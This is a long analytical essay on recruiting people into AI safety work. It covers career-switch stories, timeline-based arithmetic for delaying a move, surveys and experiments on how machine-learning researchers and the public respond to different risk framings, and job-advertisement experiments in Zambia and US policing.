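Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left without graduating. She told Forbes she had worried that she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people. Landymore retold her story in 2025 in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. By then Blair was a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and had no plans to return to MIT.

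Blair is a clear example of someone who entered the field out of urgency, though fear of dying may not have been her only reason for leaving MIT. She had gone there hoping to meet other people who wanted to make AI safe, and was apparently disappointed. She found work in the field, which many people with degrees fail to do. Landymore's account ends there, so we can't tell from it whether the job suited her or whether she would have been more useful with a degree.

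Joshua Clymer was studying mathematics and computer science at Columbia when he decided, in autumn 2022, to take a gap year, part of which he spent at the Center for AI Safety. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, from May 2023, he said he didn't expect to return to Columbia. He thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades, and he wanted to work on safety while the job still existed and he could still help prevent a catastrophe.

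Clymer's move seems to have worked. He was a project manager at the Center for AI Safety, then joined METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, where he studied how they might cause catastrophic harm. His METR profile, *Josh Clymer*, now lists him as former staff. *Joshua Clymer*, his mentor profile for the MATS fellowship, places him at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. It highlights his work on safety cases, arguments that a particular AI system is safe, and says that testimony at a Senate hearing cited one of his papers.

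Clymer was also less hasty than "dropout" suggests. He took a gap year, so he could still return to Columbia, and he had tried the new work for months before he more or less gave up on his degree. His officemate at the Center for AI Safety had left a computer science course at Stanford for similar reasons, but Marketplace didn't name him, so it's hard to find out how he got on.

Reporters like dramatic cases, such as a student who expects to die before graduation. The press therefore misses many of the failures, like the student who drops out, hears nothing back from employers and quietly re-enrols. It also misses people who switch deliberately, for example by finishing a degree and applying for a fellowship the following spring, and they are the ones to compare with Blair and Clymer.

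Recruiters have reasons to pick success stories. In her appeal to career-changers, Rodriguez described a colleague, Luca, who noticed that people had trouble finding AI safety jobs and built a platform to match them with roles. Someone who had seen it recommended him to 80,000 Hours, which hired him. She also mentioned Calum Best, who moved from global health to AI safety after the size of the decision had held him back for two years. She told his story as a warning against hesitating, but we can't tell from it whether those two years were wasted or helped him choose well.

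### Two moves that went wrong

In the summer of 2026, someone already well connected in AI safety joined a residency in the San Francisco Bay Area, fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in the field. They burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. They also cut back on some of the AI safety work they had been doing before the residency, so the field ended up with less of their time than if they had never joined.

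Another resident described the case and doubted that workload alone explained it. The person already found it hard to separate work from the rest of life, and people in the Bay Area kept talking about AI over lunch, at home and at parties, which suggests that constant exposure to the subject contributed. The resident didn't say whether the person believed time was short, so the account is better evidence that a sudden change of life can go wrong than that fear of a deadline caused the problem.

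Another account comes from someone who joined effective altruism in Washington in 2020, through a reading group and a fellowship. They had been happy working with children, but left that career after arguments about impact, and people they respected, convinced them that they were needed elsewhere. They were unhappy and unproductive for years, but carried on partly because others around them were suffering and still working.

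When they finally tried to go back, they could no longer do their old job as well, and the family support they had counted on had fallen through. The work still open to them was less interesting, with longer hours and much lower pay. They wrote that they would give about a third of their net worth to undo it all.

This person switched careers in response to the claim that they were needed, which a recruiter can make without frightening anyone. Fear doesn't seem to have driven the switch, and they didn't say they had moved into AI safety. But they saw the connection with AI forecasts themselves, and told recruiters, "Yes you may have short timelines, but I'm not ok with being collateral damage". They wanted recruiters to ask newcomers about neuroticism and agreeableness (roughly, how readily someone goes along with others) and to give people high in either trait strong arguments against switching.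 They also thought newcomers should try a project alongside their existing commitments before giving anything up.

### Who pays for a failed switch

Rodriguez assumed that people who left other causes could return to them later, but only some could. A student on leave can usually re-enrol, and a programmer can probably find another programming job. But a researcher who gives up her laboratory may find someone else in it two years later, and the person from Washington found that the way back they had planned did not exist.

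A 45-year-old hospital pharmacist might resign in January 2027 because a recruiter told her that 2027 may be decisive, and then fail to find a safety job. Her lost salary and seniority will matter little compared with everyone's other problems if the forecast was right, but she may live with the loss for 20 years if it was wrong. The financial cost of a failed attempt therefore matters most when the recruiter was mistaken about the date, and the recruiter pays almost none of it.

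This gives recruiters a reason to ask people what they would do if the move failed, though it doesn't make the appeal dishonest. Funders already offer grants to help people move into AI safety, and they could also pay for a few months of job searching afterwards. That would cost little compared with a salary and might persuade cautious people with families to try.

Age matters too. A 20-year-old has less to give up than the pharmacist, but often hasn't learned what work she is good at or how hard she can push herself for years at a time. The pharmacist probably knows both, but she needs a job that uses her two decades of experience, which an eight-week fellowship won't replace. She may also have a partner who can't move to San Francisco.

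### The cost of a month's delay

The case for hurrying rests on simple arithmetic, which Rodriguez credits to Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving. If people have 12 months left to make a difference and switching careers takes three, they have nine useful months. Someone who waits a month before starting the switch has eight, and so loses one ninth, or 11%, of the good they could have done.

With 60 months left, the same switch leaves 57 useful months, and a month's delay costs one of those 57, or less than 2%. She might even do better to spend an extra year training. That would cut her useful time from 57 months to 45, so it would pay if it made her more than 27% more productive, because 57 ÷ 45 is about 1.27. In general:

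share lost by waiting = months waited ÷ (months left − months needed to switch)

| Months left | Useful months if she starts now | Cost of waiting one month | Extra output that would justify a year's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 11% | No amount would |
| 24 | 21 | 5% | 133% |
| 60 | 57 | 2% | 27% |
| 120 | 117 | 1% | 11% |

The advice to hurry depends almost entirely on timelines. In 2025 Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate your career, each year at college is a year subtracted from it. Two more years of study would take up 40% of a five-year career but only 5% of a 40-year one. In the same article, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called AGI within five years extremely unlikely.

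By late 2026, published AI forecasts varied. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of AI able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Astral Codex Ten's somewhat older *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 25% chance that such AI will arrive after 2045.

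Forecasts can also change faster than careers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that the forecaster Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland was responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Anyone who had planned a three-year doctorate around the old date would have had to reconsider within the first year. Mowshowitz put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

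Someone who is unsure whether there are 12 months left or 60 can give each an equal chance. If she starts now, she can expect an average of 33 useful months, so a month's delay loses about 3% of them. That is much closer to the figure for 60 months than to the one for 12, because most of the work she can expect to do is in the longer case. But a year's training now has to make her 47% more productive to make up for the lost time, since it would be useless if there were only 12 months.

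This calculation treats every month of work as equally valuable, which people who favour haste would reject. If each month were worth five times as much when timelines are short, a month's delay would lose 6% of the value of her work, and the year's training would have to more than double her output to be worthwhile. Forethought argues that short timelines don't obviously deserve such extra weight. With 20 more years, the field would understand its situation better and have more money, though it might also be so crowded that few good ways to spend the money remained.

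The three months are also an assumption, and newcomers who have to wait for a fellowship round or reapply may need longer. If switching takes six months, someone with 12 months left loses 17% of her useful time by waiting one month. If it takes all 12, she will have no useful time left. People who believe the deadline is very near therefore have good reason to hurry if they are already close to the field, but reason to doubt whether they should switch if they are far from it.

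The work that short timelines favour may also be hard for newcomers. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) gave a median estimate of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence and urged non-technical people to pursue plans that could produce results in six to 12 months. He recommended pressing AI companies to slow down, or lobbying in California for a law or executive order that would force them to. He thought most non-technical people already in the field weren't following such a plan. A newcomer who needed three months to get started would miss half of a six-month campaign, and would begin without the contacts that lobbyists rely on.

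The same reasoning applies to how hard people work once they join the field. Suppose someone works 50% more than she can sustain and burns out after six months. She has done nine months' work. A colleague working at a sustainable pace would do as much in nine months, and more than six times as much if there were 57 useful months. Zabel's own assumption of a year therefore gives people no reason to work so hard that they burn out halfway through it.

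### The chance of failure

Zabel's calculation also assumes that the switch succeeds. Suppose, for example, that someone has a 25% chance of finding a safety job. Spending a month on a side project takes a ninth of her useful time, but it is worthwhile if it raises her chance of a job above about 28%. So Rodriguez's advice to build side projects can make sense even for someone with only a year left.

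The next calculation estimates how much more valuable the new work must be than the old to justify trying, both for people who quit their jobs first and for people who apply in the evenings. It assumes the same one-in-four chance and three months of preparation.

| How she tries | 12 months left | 60 months left |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her job while applying | Any more valuable | Any more valuable |
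| Quits, but can return after three months | 2.3 times as valuable | 1.2 times as valuable |
| Quits and cannot return | 5.3 times as valuable | 4.2 times as valuable |

For instance, with 12 months left, someone who quits has a one-in-four chance of working nine months in the new job, or 2.25 months on average. If she can't return to her old job, she has given up 12 months of work there, so the new work must be about 5.3 times as valuable per month (12 ÷ 2.25) for the switch to break even. Rodriguez would presumably say that it is, but someone who already works on a serious problem might be less sure.

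Changing the timeline from one year to five makes little difference to the bottom row of the table. With either timeline, keeping a way back makes a switch much easier to justify. People who disagree about the timeline can therefore still agree that newcomers should apply before they resign, ask for leave where possible, and do a trial project first. Evening applications may be slower or worse than full-time ones, which the table doesn't account for, and some people with demanding jobs and small children can't manage them at all.

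### How many career changers find and keep jobs

Figures from the programmes cover mainly the people they admitted. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety, which is encouraging for anyone with a place. If its summer 2026 fellows do equally well, about 100 of them will find such work. But such a figure leaves out the other 2,077 applicants for that round. Some of them will have found safety jobs by another route, and some may have quit a job to prepare.

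The 80% figure also doesn't show how long fellows stayed in safety work. It could include a fellow who burned out after six months as well as one who was still doing good work after five years, who is worth far more to the field.

A count of people who stay in AI safety should include those who leave their first employer but keep working in the field. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who entered the field because of Geoffrey Hinton's warning, left the UK's AI Security Institute after a year. According to Shapira, she wanted to speak her mind freely, and she now writes about AI safety independently.

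Recruiters generally treat a changed plan as a success, as 80,000 Hours does when it counts career shifts. The person from Washington objected to this, saying "my plans changed and it was bad. How is that counted?" In most such totals, it would count as one more career change. For a fairer figure, an organisation could contact everyone two years after advising them, ask whether they would make the same choice again, and subtract from its total some of the good they had been doing in their old jobs. It would have to try hard to reach people who regretted the move, since they may not want to hear from it.

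### Comparing hurried and deliberate switchers

No known dataset compares people who switched in a hurry with people who took their time. A fellowship could start one by asking applicants when they first considered the move, how much time they think is left and whether they could return to their old work. It could then follow every applicant, including those it rejected, and record who found a job, who stayed in the field and who returned to their old work.

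People who switch careers quickly would also differ from slower switchers in other ways. A 21-year-old with no dependants can move to another city in a month, while a parent with a mortgage may need a year, whatever either believes about AI. Quick switchers may also have the best offers.

Comparing people who decide just before and just after an application deadline could partly solve this problem. Someone who decides to switch a week before a fellowship closes can apply at once, while someone who decides just after it closes may have to wait six months for the next round. The two probably have similar motives, and which of them has to wait is mostly luck. If the people who had to wait got in more often and stayed longer, that would suggest haste does harm. If many of them never applied, that would support Rodriguez's fear that people who put off the decision don't come back to it. Researchers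 would have to find both groups through introductory courses or careers advisers, because a fellowship has no record of people who lose interest before they apply.

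## Which framings appeal to machine-learning researchers

Machine-learning researchers can often join AI safety without leaving their jobs. If they have some freedom in what they study, they can spend part of a year on alignment and keep their salaries and students. If the attempt fails, they lose less than someone who had to change careers, so recruiters have put some effort into finding out what persuades these researchers.

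Studies of which framings appeal to machine-learning researchers measure different things. A researcher might enjoy an essay about AI risk but disagree with it, agree with it but keep working on image recognition, or start an alignment project that turns out to be useless. Liking a text, agreeing with it, changing one's research and doing good research are separate outcomes, and a framing that does well on one may do badly on another. For example, an essay that avoids every controversial claim is easy to like and agree with, but gives readers little reason to change what they do.

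### Eight introductions to AI safety

In 2022 Vael Gates and a colleague paid about 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, to go through eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

The researchers' clear favourite was the opening of "More is Different for AI", a series of blog posts in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argues that AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow. Next came a recorded talk by Gates on what AI researchers think about the future of AI, and an essay by Sam Bowman urging his colleagues in language processing to engage with safety. John Schulman's "Frequent arguments about alignment" and Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" were in the middle, followed by a talk by Paul Christiano.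 The researchers liked Ajeya Cotra's "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" less, and ranked a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk last.

In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and more from people who work on AI. They disliked philosophy and speculation, and some disliked the emphasis on existential risk or fear. Some people in AI safety have reached similar conclusions. When interviewees for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were asked about the movement's mistakes, they commonly mentioned relying too much on theoretical arguments and putting people off with weird or extreme views.

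The eight introductions differed in topic, author, length and almost everything else, so the apparent preference for technical framing may have other causes. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction, so his readers had less to object to. He was also the kind of person they respected. One reader of the results suspected that an argument that sounds deep from a famous researcher would sound speculative from a stranger, and suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped.

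No single difference explains the whole ranking. Gates's talk came near the top even though Gates is not an AI researcher, the talk was entirely about alignment and existential risk, and it was longer than Carlsmith's (48 minutes assigned against 37). Christiano had excellent technical credentials and did worse. It may have helped that Gates's talk was about the opinions of people like the audience. It may also have helped that the participants knew Gates was running the study, although they were willing to criticise the talk.

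The least popular talk, Carlsmith's, argued calmly and step by step for a risk that he put far below even odds, so it wasn't doom framing either. None of the eight introductions much resembled Jeffrey Ladish's "we might all die", so the pilot can't show how researchers would respond to that message. It is better evidence that many of them dislike long philosophical arguments.

Nobody asked the participants how much each introduction changed their minds. One person who discussed the results guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field. If so, the most popular introduction might not be the one that recruits the most people.

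### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Gates talked with 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, which gave a better chance to see what persuades them. Nearly all had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences.

Gates asked machine-learning researchers when, if ever, they expected AI to become as generally capable as people, and then presented two arguments for worrying about it. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the other was that they will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on both. Many of those who disagreed thought that engineers would test the systems and fix the problems, or wouldn't design them that way.

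Of the 55 researchers who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments, so the share among all 97 researchers was probably lower. If nobody else was interested, it was 13%.

Almost all of the interested researchers said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive to work on AI safety. The others had their own priorities, thought they were a poor fit, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. A recruiter could improve the tone of her message without meeting any of these objections. A list of ten projects suited to someone who works on, say, reinforcement learning might help more, whether it followed a warning about extinction or a discussion of an interesting bug.

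Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a high rate for one conversation, and ChatGPT can't explain it, because it wasn't released until that November.

But the researchers were asked only whether the interview had affected their beliefs, so one who came away more convinced that the subject was nonsense could have said yes. There was also no comparison group, and "something new at work" could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a project. None of the dozen or so people who reported a new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, so what people say about their plans just after hearing an argument may be a bad measure of recruitment.

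Gates later analysed the results to see which researchers were most receptive. People who expected human-level AI sooner tended to be more interested in alignment research, and those who didn't think it would happen at all rarely worried about it. Academics were somewhat more interested than people in industry. Researchers in optimisation and computer vision seemed less interested than others, but Gates called the data on subfields chaotic and didn't trust most of it.

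The link with timelines is a problem for anyone who wants to recruit researchers with technical puzzles alone. If researchers think alignment is worth working on partly because they expect powerful AI soon, a message that never mentions dates leaves out part of what would persuade them. But an honest forecast need not be alarming. Some of the interviewees didn't know what AI systems could already do in 2022, and learning that alone might have shifted a sceptical researcher's view.

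Researchers who rejected the arguments also had a lower average h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written, and researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments. These findings are only weak evidence against the claim that the arguments persuade mainly people who know little about AI, because Gates looked at dozens of relationships and some would appear by chance. A high h-index also partly reflects a long career, and h-index made no difference to whether people wanted to work on alignment.

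### Are the unconcerned just unfamiliar with the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) drew a list of common objections to AI safety from 42 of Gates's interviews and put them to a new sample. Field invited 1,090 people by email, most of them authors at one large conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. The respondents were mainly academics, with some engineers and researchers from industry. About 9% worked on AI safety, and most of those came from a safety fellowship in Cambridge.

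Roughly 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They presumably thought that somebody should look into the danger and that people like Soares exaggerate it, so a calm technical message might suit them.

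Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. A system built to cure diseases and another built to make money would both do better if nobody switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results don't support that.)

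People who knew more about AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a fairly weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

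Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. If so, a good technical introduction would make researchers more concerned, and better explanations could bring many of them into AI safety work.

Researchers' views on AI risk could also affect how familiar they are with the terms. A researcher who worries about AI has a reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary, while one who finds the idea silly will soon stop reading. Safety researchers alone could produce most of the correlation, because they use the terms at work and were far less likely than others to call the risks overstated. If they also scored two points higher on the five-step familiarity scale, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, the gap between them and everyone else would give a correlation of about −0.19 even with no relationship within either group. Recalculating the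 correlation without safety researchers would test this.

People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is more or less what instrumental convergence predicts. Many of them had apparently reached this conclusion without knowing the term. Even in their own subject, 43% said they had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, though most people who train models do it every day.

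The survey included a small experiment that is closer to a test of framing than anything in the pilot. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings and compared their opinions before and after reading it. One was from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", a respected researcher's summary of the alignment problem. Another was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which describes a vivid, emotional near-future scenario. The other two were an older warning about technology by Bill Joy and, as a control, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

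Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the type of reading made no clear difference. Participants found the reading by Russell the most plausible. One complained that a reading contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to a forecast that simply extended a line on a graph. The conference authors had made much the same complaints in the pilot.

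Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference. If an alarming text irritated some people into quitting the survey, the results would also leave out their opinions. Russell and Aschenbrenner differ in reputation and in what they predict, so even a clear result wouldn't have isolated the effect of tone. Still, an alarming reading didn't convert these researchers or visibly turn them against the subject.

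### The book that three people named

A data scientist in Finland who helped run her local effective altruism group couldn't understand why her friends were so worried about AI. She had a master's degree in computer science and built language software for a living. Her experience was almost the opposite of what one would expect from the pilot.

She began with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a technical paper that seems made for someone like her, but it didn't persuade her. The technical framing made the work look sensible but unnecessary. The paper appeared to list good engineering habits that everyone in the industry already needed, so she assumed that companies would solve these problems anyway.

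Later she read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's long book on how advanced AI might escape human control. Parts of it, including a passage on AI systems made by aliens, seemed so strange to her that she took the risk less seriously than before. She much preferred *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell related the risk to existing technology and tried not to sound frightening. So far, she had reacted as the conference authors had.

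She then joined an online course on AI safety and looked for other participants who had worked in machine learning before they became interested in safety. She found three, and all of them said that *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them.

After she published this, another participant she had contacted pointed out that they hadn't mentioned the book. She said she had left them out because they seemed to have become interested in AI safety before machine learning. But they had studied a little AI at university beforehand, so she acknowledged that the count might be three out of four.

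Three or four people on one course are too few to generalize from, and they had all found AI safety interesting enough to study. Anyone who hated the book wouldn't have been there to ask. But the anecdote shows a problem with average ratings. A recruiter needs a few people who respond strongly, and it may not matter much if everyone else is bored or annoyed.

Suppose 100 researchers read a pleasant technical essay and give it an average score of 5 out of 7, and one of them starts an alignment project. Another 100 read a strange philosophical book. Ninety-five of them score it 3, and the other five score it 7 and start projects. The book's average is 3.2, so it would rank well below the essay in a study like Gates's, even though it recruited five times as many people. But the essay might still be better if the book's other 95 readers told their students that AI safety is for cranks.

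The data scientist's friends gave her another reason to doubt that reading matters as much as recruiters hope. When she asked what they had read before they were convinced, most said something like "I always knew it was important and interesting", and that this was why they had started reading. A text may mainly help people who already feel this way find each other.

A short passage on MIRI's website affected one reader more than all of *Superintelligence*. It suggested to anyone who wasn't yet afraid that civilisation's future may depend on writing code that works the first time it is run for real. The message is frightening, but it is in a programmer's terms. Her reaction suggests that some technical people object less to alarm itself than to alarm they can't connect with their own experience.

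### What researchers worry about now

The pilot and the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, and researchers have heard much more about AI risk since. In the 2022 interviews, 41% of participants had heard of AI alignment. Among the academics in Field's later survey, 70% knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The samples differ, but familiarity has very likely grown.

Existential risk is not the main concern of most researchers, despite their familiarity with the idea. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of the answers were about existential risk and 4% about alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) came up more often. Answers about existential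 risk, alignment and control, superintelligent systems, loss of human agency and unspecified safety fears together make up at most 12% of the total.

People can take a danger seriously without naming it as their top concern. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16%. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, but a researcher who gives AI catastrophe the same odds may still think about misinformation more often, because it is already happening.

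Opinion also depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 AI experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe by 2030 if things carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion, either of which is far less severe than human extinction. The experts were not all machine-learning researchers. Even so, a recruiter who talks about serious near-term harm should find many experts who agree with her.

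A recruiter could open with cyberattacks or misuse, which many researchers already worry about, and raise loss of control later. This might bring in more people, but some would stay with the topic that first attracted them, as supporters of plain warnings fear.

The most direct recent test of a doom-framed message was a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a physicist, for another 35 before taking audience questions. Kestin and Soares compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed AI largely unimpeded rose from about 50% to about 70%.

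| How much people had heard about the arguments | Number | Estimate rose | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

(One person had heard nothing at all.)

The warning persuaded newcomers and had little effect on people who already knew the arguments, as one would expect of any argument. Two experts, 20% of the group, lowered their estimate. The experts were people who claimed expert knowledge of the arguments about AI risk, so the group could include a lawyer who had read about AI risk and leave out a professor of computer vision.

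The survey also provides little evidence about people a doom message might repel, because they could choose not to attend. Before the talk, attendees' median estimate was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The two surveys worded the question differently, but much of the gap is probably a selection effect, because the talk's title revealed the speaker's view in advance. The speaker also helped write up the results, which is a possible source of bias. There was no comparison group that heard a gentler talk, and no one reported whether attendees later changed what they worked on.

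### Why the public is a different audience

The clearest experimental result against extinction messages comes from a study of the general public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a politician in mind.

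Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, the age at which many people enter AI safety, ranking fourth of the six.

The method forces people to choose, so it shows how the messages compare but not whether the weakest has any effect. Someone might find all four messages on the screen moving and still have to mark one as the least compelling. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can lower a whole theme's score, as happened with mental health. None of the messages presented AI safety as an interesting research problem, so the test didn't compare doom framing with technical framing.

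Recruiting researchers also differs from mobilising the public. Choosing the message with the best average response makes sense for a public campaign, which needs a great many people to do something small, but a research programme needs a few suitable people to do something large. If one American adult in 2,000 had both the skills for alignment research and the inclination to switch to it, a sample of 1,063 would probably include at most one such person, whose preferences would barely affect the average.

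In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people in the AI safety community are unusual because they can hear messages about their own deaths and still act effectively, whereas many others respond defensively. If so, the selection effect would differ from the one that critics of doom framing describe. The message would filter out people who can't bear to think about death, and those who remain might be calmer than average. Trippenbach and colleagues present this as a question for further research, and the public test can't answer it.

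### From liking a text to doing good research

The studies of researchers mostly stop at liking and agreement. The table gives the furthest that each piece of evidence reaches.

| Evidence | People | Furthest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with eight introductions | About 28 conference authors | Agreement |
| Interviews and follow-up | 97 researchers | Possibly changed research: 15% did something new at work |
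| Field's random readings | 111 AI experts, 87 after the readings | Agreement |
| Enquiry on an online course | Three or four people with some background in AI | Changed interests, from memory |
| Kestin and Soares' survey | 89 people at a public talk | Agreement |
| Trippenbach and colleagues' message test | 1,063 members of the public | Preference among messages for political action |

Technical messages may plausibly recruit more machine-learning researchers, since these researchers say they prefer such messages and ask for specific problems to work on, but nobody has shown that they do. The studies that compared texts didn't check what people did afterward. Only the follow-up to Gates's interviews comes close to measuring a change in research, and it didn't compare framings.

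A conference could test these framings fairly cheaply by emailing its authors an invitation to apply for small alignment grants. Half the emails would open with the risk of extinction and half with an unsolved technical problem. The sender, length, list of projects and grant amount would be the same in both versions. If 1% of authors responded to one version and 2% to the other, the organisers would need to send each version to about 2,300 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

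They would then have roughly 70 applicants. They could see who completed a project and, after a year or two, have reviewers judge the results without knowing which email each person had received. With so few projects, the reviewers would probably notice only a large difference in quality, and many good alignment projects take longer than two years to look good.

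## What recruitment experiments in other fields show

Employers in other fields have randomly varied their job advertisements and then followed the people who applied. The jobs were in village health and policing rather than research, and the advertisements didn't warn of extinction. But a well-designed experiment of this kind can directly measure how the message affects who applies, which a survey of people already in AI safety can't do.

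### Two posters in Zambia

In 2010 the Zambian government was creating a new civil service job, the community health assistant, and wanted two in each of 167 rural communities. Officials hoped the prospect of a career would attract skilled people but feared it would put off those who wanted to help their neighbours. The health ministry's director of human resources asked whether the recruits would be "connected to the community".

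Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, randomly divided 48 districts into two equal groups. In one group, the recruitment poster included the words "gain skills and boost your career" and listed the more senior medical jobs people could move up to. In the other, it included the question "Want to serve your community?" and mentioned preventing illness among family and neighbours. The required qualifications and training were the same. The districts were far apart, so few people were likely to see both posters.

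The two posters attracted similar numbers of applicants, but those who answered the career poster had better exam results. They were also more likely to hope to reach a higher-ranking health job (25%, compared with 19% of those who answered the community poster). They seemed a little less attached to their communities, though that difference could easily have been due to chance.

If the government had kept promising careers to only one group, that promise might have made its members work harder, whoever they were. So all the recruits trained together for a year and heard the same things about promotion. To check whether their expectations had converged, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among possible benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 16% of their beans on a good future career, and the others put 12%. Nearly two years later, the figures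 were 16% and 15%. The two groups by then expected much the same from the job, so any difference in their work probably came from who had applied.

Over 18 months, recruits who had answered the career poster made 29% more household visits than those who had answered the community poster, and organised nearly twice as many community meetings. In the career-poster districts, the number of women giving birth at health centres rose by 30% relative to the community-poster districts. About 21% of young children in the community-poster districts were underweight. The share was about five percentage points lower in the career-poster districts, although that estimate is less certain. Recruits from the two groups were equally likely to stay.

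A possible flaw is that people who had signed up to serve their neighbours may have become discouraged when they learned that the job was part of a career path. Ashraf and colleagues thought this unlikely, because only 4% of that group dropped out during training and the gap in visits didn't shrink over time, but they couldn't rule it out.

### Why the strongest applicants were alike

Local panels favoured people with good exam results, and the recruits they chose were equally community-minded in both groups of districts. If the government had picked recruits at random, those from the career districts would have been slightly less community-minded than the others.

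Ashraf and colleagues explain this by the applicants' other options. A very able person can earn more elsewhere, so she will take a village health job only if she cares a lot about the village. Someone with fewer options might take it just for the career. A career poster therefore attracts some people who care less, but they are mostly weaker applicants, and the panels turn them down.

Something similar could happen in AI safety. In the worked screening example, the doom message still led to a larger share of urgency-driven entrants after screening, because the programme admitted each type of applicant at the same rate regardless of which message they had answered. If the extra urgency-driven applicants were mostly weak, a programme that takes about one applicant in 20 would reject nearly all of them, and the difference in who enters under each message could disappear.

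Ashraf and colleagues expect their result to hold elsewhere only if people know that the job helps others, selectors can recognise ability, and able people can earn more in other jobs. The last condition is doubtful in AI safety. AI companies also employ safety researchers, so a fellowship can lead to a very well-paid job, and a brilliant engineer might apply without caring much about the danger. Even if better-paid alternatives do keep out people with weak motives, the strong applicants who remain might be turning down large salaries out of curiosity or out of fear, depending on which message reached them.

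The Zambian results are also evidence against relying on screening alone. Exam scores and the other recorded traits explained only 44% of the gap in household visits. The rest came from unmeasured qualities, so the government couldn't have found equally good recruits just by requiring higher exam scores from people who answered the community poster.

### Postcards for police recruits

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Changing Police Recruitment Messages Attracts a Larger and More Diverse Applicant Pool* describes a 2018 study by Elizabeth Linos and notes that many American police departments have struggled to attract a wider range of qualified applicants. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, Linos tested postcards that appealed to service, impact, the challenge of the job or its career benefits, and compared them with sending no card.

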